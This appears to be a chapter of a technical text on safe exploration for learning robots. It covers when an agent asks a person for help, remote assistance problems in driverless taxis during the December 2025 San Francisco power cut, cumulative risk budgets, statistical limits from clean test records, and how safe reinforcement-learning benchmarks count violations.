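In *When to Ask for Help*, the agent calls a person once it seems to be stuck, rather than asking what to do before it acts. A classifier estimates whether the agent can still get back from its current state, and the agent calls when the estimate falls below 0.5. The person then resets the environment and labels some of the recorded states, which improves the classifier.

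*When to Ask for Help* reports that its agent needed up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods. On simulated object-manipulation tasks, the agent called for help about 100 times, and less often as training went on. A simulated cheetah that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

These numbers are low enough for one person to manage, but the method is suitable only for errors that a person can undo. After calling for help, the agent could take random actions until the person came, which gave the classifier more varied examples of being stuck. This would be unwise for a real robot that had, for example, just spilled hot oil. In a simulated maze, the classifier also labelled everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. This helped with the task but would discourage a robot from exploring safe places.

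Driverless taxis now ask people for help on public roads. When a car can't proceed or is unsure how to, it contacts a remote assistant, who usually gives guidance without steering. Operating these taxis has exposed several problems that the proofs don't cover.

### While the robot waits

The model of Plaut and colleagues assumes that the state stays the same until the answer arrives. In practice, the state can change while the robot waits, so the answer applies to an earlier state. Under local generalisation, this delay can introduce an error of up to $L$ times the distance the state has moved. That error is negligible for a robot standing in front of a cooker, but not for one losing its grip on a pan.

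*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds for the driverless-car companies that supplied figures. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, reported 150 milliseconds for assistants in the country and 250 for those overseas. At 30 mph, a car travels more than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, and another 67 metres if the assistant then thinks for five seconds.

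A robot should therefore ask before it starts an unfamiliar action, while it can still wait safely. For example, it should ask about the grip while the pan is still on the cooker. The action description also needs a time limit for the answer and a fallback in case none comes. Plaut recommends doing nothing or following a safe fallback policy until help arrives. Several car companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time, but pulling over can also do harm, as it did in the Cruise crash.

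### When the answer is wrong

A person may know no more about an untried action than the robot does. If the mentor would have turned the unfamiliar knob and filled the kitchen with gas, a robot that does the same has zero regret, because regret is measured against what the mentor would have done. A theorem that limits regret would still hold, but it wouldn't prevent the accident. Operators should let mentors answer "I don't know" and have the robot treat that answer as a refusal.

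People also make mistakes about familiar things. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Waymo had said that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestions. Such an automatic check is useful, but it is least likely to work when the car requests help because it can't interpret the scene.

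The theoretical mentor follows the same policy however many questions came before, but a real person who has approved 999 harmless requests may approve the next one without looking. Asking more often can then make the robot less safe, because each question gets less thought. An operator can test the person's attention by mixing in questions whose right answer is "no". To show with 95% confidence that the person catches at least 95% of dangerous requests, the operator would need 59 such tests without a miss, spread through ordinary shifts.

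### The San Francisco power cut

Many robots may also need an answer at the same moment. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

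KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the cars stood still while they waited. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that over 1,500 cars stalled. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which could count the same car more than once. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. SFCTA says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. An emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline was on hold for 53 minutes.

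Each car's request was cautious on its own. Fortune (2025) quoted Koopman, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". This distinction matters when judging whether a learning robot is safe, because testing one robot at a time would not have revealed the problem.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). In AutoRT, one person watched at most five mobile robots. Whether one assistant for every 43 cars is enough depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies in Markey's inquiry refused to disclose.

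Suppose 70 people answer questions from 3,000 cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 140 questions a minute. If each car asks once an hour, 50 questions arrive each minute, and the staff are busy about a third of the time. Now suppose the power fails and 1,000 of the cars each have a new question two minutes after their last answer. Answering them all promptly would take 200 people. With 70, the queue grows until each car waits about five minutes for every answer, even if the other cars ask nothing.

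Waiting can also make the situation worse. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Handling each car's request separately, in the order received, would not have achieved this.

Waymo has since changed the system so that it can notify all its cars of a regional power cut, and they no longer need to request confirmation at dark signals. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that this is safe. If none led to a crash and the crossings were independent, the crash rate is below about one in 2,300 crossings, with 95% confidence. But people had confirmed some of those crossings, so they are weaker evidence about cars that cross without confirmation. Any mistake in the shared information would also reach every car at once.

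The change applies only to power cuts. In August 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported that the cars kept encountering situations they had no prepared response for. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A storm, like a power cut, can make the surroundings unfamiliar to many cars at once, though that may not be why these cars got stuck.

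A company with robots in thousands of homes would face the same problem if a city lost power. It could hire enough people to handle the worst hour, but most of them would have little to do on other days. A cheaper precaution is to make sure every robot can wait safely for much longer than an answer normally takes. For example, a robot that has put down the pan and turned off the cooker can wait all night, as long as it isn't blocking the door.

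## Setting a limit on total risk and checking that it was kept

A robot that can wait safely for an answer still runs some risk whenever it acts, and this risk adds up. In the earlier example with abort conditions, the residual risk was 0.00017 per action. If the robot takes 10,000 such actions, and its owner replaces it whenever necessary, the expected number of unrecoverable losses is about 1.7. The chance of at least one is

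$$1 - (1 - 0.00017)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.82.$$

At 30 exploratory actions a day per robot, a single robot takes 11 months to reach 10,000 actions, and a fleet of 1,000 takes eight hours.

### Working backwards from the total

An operator should set the limit on total risk before the limit for each action. If the chance of any loss over 10,000 actions must be no more than 1%, each action can have a risk of at most about one in a million.

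Dividing the total by the number of actions works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to turn a limit on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state into a limit on a sum. The inequality holds even if the risks are related, as when all the actions take place on the same wet floor. The operator can also give some actions a larger share of the total than others.

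Each kind of harm needs its own limit on total risk. A company might accept a 1% chance of wrecking a robot, but nobody should accept a 1% chance of killing a resident. If the limit for a death is one in a million over a project of 10,000 actions, splitting it equally allows each action a one in ten billion chance of causing a death.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose each trial has a probability $p$ of ending in a loss. The chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

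$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. The same calculation gave the 299 trials needed to test a fallback.

To show that the risk is below one in a million, an operator needs about three million trials without a loss. At one trial a minute, day and night, that takes nearly six years. A single loss in $n$ trials raises the upper limit on the risk to about $4.7/n$, so the operator would need 4.7 million trials in total. Showing that the risk is below one in ten billion would take about 30 billion trials without a loss.

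The calculation also assumes that future actions carry the same risk as the tested ones, which is generally false for a robot that explores. A million safe pushes of tins provide very little evidence about the risk of turning an unfamiliar knob for the first time. The robot's policy also changes as it learns, so part of its record comes from policies it no longer follows. The operator can freeze the policy while the robot collects a batch of data, but the actions in that batch may still be new.

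Safeguards are easier to test than actions, because they can stay the same while the actions change. Suppose at most one action in a thousand would lead to ruin without the safeguards, and the safeguards fail in at most one in a thousand of those cases. The risk per action is then at most one in a million. Checking each of the two figures takes about 3,000 clean trials, while checking the combined risk directly would take three million. But engineers can stage only the hazards they know about, and the estimate of how many actions would lead to ruin still depends on an assumption about untried actions.

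In a simulator, the operator can treat a whole learning run as one trial, so that each trial includes the changes in the policy. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs end in a loss, the operator needs 299 complete runs without a loss. Fast simulators make this practical. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of simulated safety tasks in which a simple arm can complete 500 million training steps in 13 minutes on one graphics processor. At that speed, 299 runs of that length take about 65 hours. The result covers only the hazards that the simulator models.

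*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical results, such as a method having fewer collisions in one set of tests. An operator can't collect enough data on a real robot to show statistically that a risk is as low as one in ten billion. The operator instead needs a physical reason why the harm can't happen, such as a closed gas valve or motors too weak to injure anyone.

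### Limits on the average, the episode and the step

Most research on safe reinforcement learning limits the average cost instead of the chance of a loss. Suppose a cleaning robot incurs a cost of 1 for each bump into furniture and 1,000 for falling down the stairs and breaking beyond repair. The limit is an average of 5 per session. The robot bumps into something twice in every session, and in one of 1,000 sessions it also falls down the stairs. Its average cost is

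$$\frac{999 \times 2 + 1{,}002}{1{,}000} = 3.$$

The robot has kept to the limit, and it is a wreck. Other kinds of limit would have given a different verdict on the same record:

| What the limit applies to | Example of a limit | Result for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | At most 5 per session on average | Kept, with an average of 3 |
| Average of the worst cases | At most 50 on average in the worst 1% of sessions | Broken, with an average of 102 |
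| Cost per episode | At most 5 in every session | Broken in the session with the fall |
| Cost per step | At most 1 at every step | Broken at the moment of the fall |
| Chance of any loss | At most 1% over all 1,000 sessions | Broken, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 per session adds up to 63% |

Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst cases. Kushwaha and colleagues recommend such measures for rare events with severe results. Because conditional value at risk is still an average, a loose enough limit on it can permit a loss.

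A robot can keep to a limit per episode by tracking how much of it remains, much as SOOPER does with predicted costs. Wachi and colleagues show that the total cost stays within the limit exactly when no step's cost exceeds the amount remaining before that step. Keeping to the limit therefore prevents a fall only if the cost assigned to a fall exceeds the amount remaining. If the designer had set the cost of a fall at 3, the robot could bump into furniture twice and fall down the stairs in every session without exceeding the limit of 5.

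Limits on every step suit quantities that the robot can measure and control, such as the torque of its motors. But no robot can promise with certainty that an untried action won't cause a fall. For unrecoverable outcomes, the best choice is a limit on the chance of any loss over the whole project:

$$P\big(\text{the robot ever enters an unrecoverable state}\big) \le \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the total the operator has chosen. Strict limits on force and speed at every step then help the robot to stay within it.

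According to Wachi and colleagues, this kind of limit is hard to handle directly, so most methods use approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation limits the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. It is conservative, because if a robot lies at the bottom of the stairs for 100 steps, that counts as 100 violations. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a cost that is 1 when the robot enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, so its expected total equals the probability of failure.

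That is only true without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a fall at the start, so a robot could meet the limit by falling late.

### How benchmarks count violations

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the first widely used benchmark for this problem. A simulated robot moves to a target, presses buttons or pushes a box, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which it does something unsafe, such as touching a vase. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) recommends measuring the cost of the final policy and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps.

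Checking only a learner's final policies can miss most of the harm done during training. Across 18 environments, one constrained method's final policies exceeded the cost limit by 3% as much as an unconstrained learner's did, but its cost rate over the whole of training was 25% of the unconstrained learner's.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can "average away" early harm. If a robot breaks ten vases in its first 1,000 steps and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 1% after those steps to 0.001% after a million, even though the vases are still broken. When losses are unrecoverable, the operator should therefore count the total number of losses instead of using the rate.

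Safety-Gymnasium, a successor from 2023, also measures safety by adding up costs. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses, these cover touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits. CRAX is a newer and much faster successor, and its designers also measure violations during training. If $C(t)$ is the average cost of an episode after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the limit and $T$ is the length of training, their score is

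$$\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\{0,\; C(t) - d\}\,dt.$$

A score of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by half the budget on average, counting periods within the limit as zero. Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on a task in which a humanoid must walk without exceeding a speed limit. All four met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. One of the three exceeded it by more than the whole budget on average.

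This score is useful for detecting frequent, minor violations, but it can miss unrecoverable ones. The limit in CRAX is 25 per episode, so a robot with a cost of 24 in every episode gets a perfect score of zero. In the walking task, only speeding adds to the cost. A fall ends the episode without adding any, so a humanoid that falls immediately has little time to break the speed limit. Another CRAX task does include falls in the cost.

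Research papers also differ in which part of training they count:

- *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training periods in which the average cost was over the limit, but leaves out the first 30% of training.
- *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts violations throughout training and reports when 90% of them had occurred. The number fell significantly in the later stages.
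- *CAPSULE* (2026) counts violations in ten separate evaluation episodes after each update, not in the training itself.
- *Bullet-Safety-Gym* leaves safe exploration during training outside its scope.

If violations are most common early on, leaving out the first 30% removes the period that matters most to someone whose only robot is learning. Ray and colleagues argue that a measure should include all of the agent's actual experience, and they are right when the measure is used to judge exploration.

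### Benchmarks for robot policies

Recent benchmarks for vision-language-action policies mostly test what a robot does after training. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 simulated tasks, including avoiding a moving hand and refusing dangerous instructions. In the physical tasks, any safety violation ends the attempt and counts as a failure.

The best policy overall was π0.5. In the hardest test of moving around a person's hand, where the hand held an unfamiliar object, it completed 51% of its attempts and collided in 10%. Training on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 had reduced the collision rate from 12.7% to 10%, which is still 100,000 times the one-in-a-million limit. Not every collision is ruinous, but the benchmark doesn't distinguish those that are.

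Each of these figures comes from 150 attempts: ten trials on each of five tasks, repeated for three training seeds. Even if the policy had never collided, the test would have shown only that its collision rate was below about 2%. Averages from a few training runs can also look more reliable than they are. On two CRAX tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, and the range of uncertainty grew when Tomilin and colleagues increased the number of runs to 20.

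Kim and colleagues surveyed work up to April 2026 and found a shortage of safety benchmarks for robots that handle objects. Several have appeared since. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) concerns the gap between completing a task and completing it safely, and *SafeStage* (2026) evaluates safety before, during and after a task.

Safety Gym, CRAX and LIBERO-Safety all start each attempt with a fresh scene, so any damage the robot does is gone by the next attempt. Ray and colleagues reject defining safety as reversibility, because some irreversible actions are good. A benchmark could still make particular losses permanent.

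Benchmarks with infrequent resets, such as the cliff tasks in *Leave no Trace*, come closer. *When to Ask for Help* uses a maze with trenches that the agent can enter but not leave, although the environment resets after 500 steps.

*You Only Live Once* (2022) goes furthest by giving the agent data from a related environment and then a single long trial, with no resets or human help, so getting stuck is permanent. But it measures success by task completion, which doesn't distinguish an agent that wrecked something from one that only got lost.

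A benchmark for permanent loss could end the whole learning run at the first unrecoverable state and report how many runs never reached one. It would need far more runs than usual. CRAX's standard is ten runs per method, and even if all ten avoided a loss, that would show only that fewer than 26% of runs end in one.

### Spending a risk budget

An operator without such a benchmark can still plan and monitor a project's risk. Suppose a household robot has to learn to handle objects in a kitchen, and its owner accepts a 1% chance of wrecking the robot.

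1. **Set the total before collecting any data.** The people who would bear the harm should agree to it. Each kind of harm gets a separate total, so the 1% doesn't cover injuries.

2. **Allot the total to batches of similar actions.** The risk per action should be a cautious estimate based on physical limits, simulations and tests of the safeguards. The operator should also keep a reserve, because some estimates will be wrong.

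| Batch | Actions | Estimated risk per action | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing soft toys | 5,000 | 1 in 5 million | 0.1% |
| Pushing full tins | 2,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.2% |
| Carrying a full pan | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Reserve | | | 0.2% |

3. **Count the risk as spent even if nothing goes wrong.** A safe batch doesn't earn back its share. An operator who allowed a fresh 1% after each of ten safe batches would have accepted a total risk of about 9.6%.

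4. **Count near misses.** A near miss is an event that one more failure would have turned into a loss, such as a pan that slipped before the fallback put it down. Near misses are more common than losses, so they can reveal a bad estimate sooner. Suppose the operator assumes that one near miss in 100 becomes a loss. The estimate for carrying a pan then implies one near miss per 1,000 attempts, or 0.5 in the batch. If that is right, the chance of three or more is only 1.4%, so a third near miss is strong evidence that the risk is higher than planned.

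5. **Write down in advance what halts collection.** In this batch, the robot should stop after any loss, after the third near miss, or after any harm that nobody had listed. It should also stop if a safeguard fails a routine test. An operator who decides afterwards will be tempted to explain away the third near miss in order to finish the batch.

6. **Weigh the next batch against its risk.** If $p$ is the chance that the batch causes a loss, $L$ is the cost of the loss and $V$ is the value of the data, the batch is worth running only if $V > pL$ and $p$ fits within the remaining budget. With a robot worth $20,000, the pan batch has an expected loss of $100, so data worth $2,000 would justify it. If the likely loss were a kitchen fire costing $500,000, the expected loss would be $2,500 and the batch should not go ahead.

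The operator can't use near misses to predict harms that happen all at once, like the spark in the gas-filled kitchen, and has to rely on physical precautions against them.

The value of a batch also tends to fall as data accumulate, as it did in the PlayWorld experiments, but the risk per action may stay the same. The operator should therefore estimate $V$ again before each batch instead of approving the whole project at the start.

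*Metis AI* (2026) cites a 1974 result by the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, waiting has value because it preserves the ability to choose differently once more information arrives. If a better simulator of sloshing liquids will be ready in three months, the operator should compare carrying the pan today with carrying it in three months, when a simulation may have shown which grips spill. Waiting slows learning for those three months, but the operator can still run the batch afterwards.
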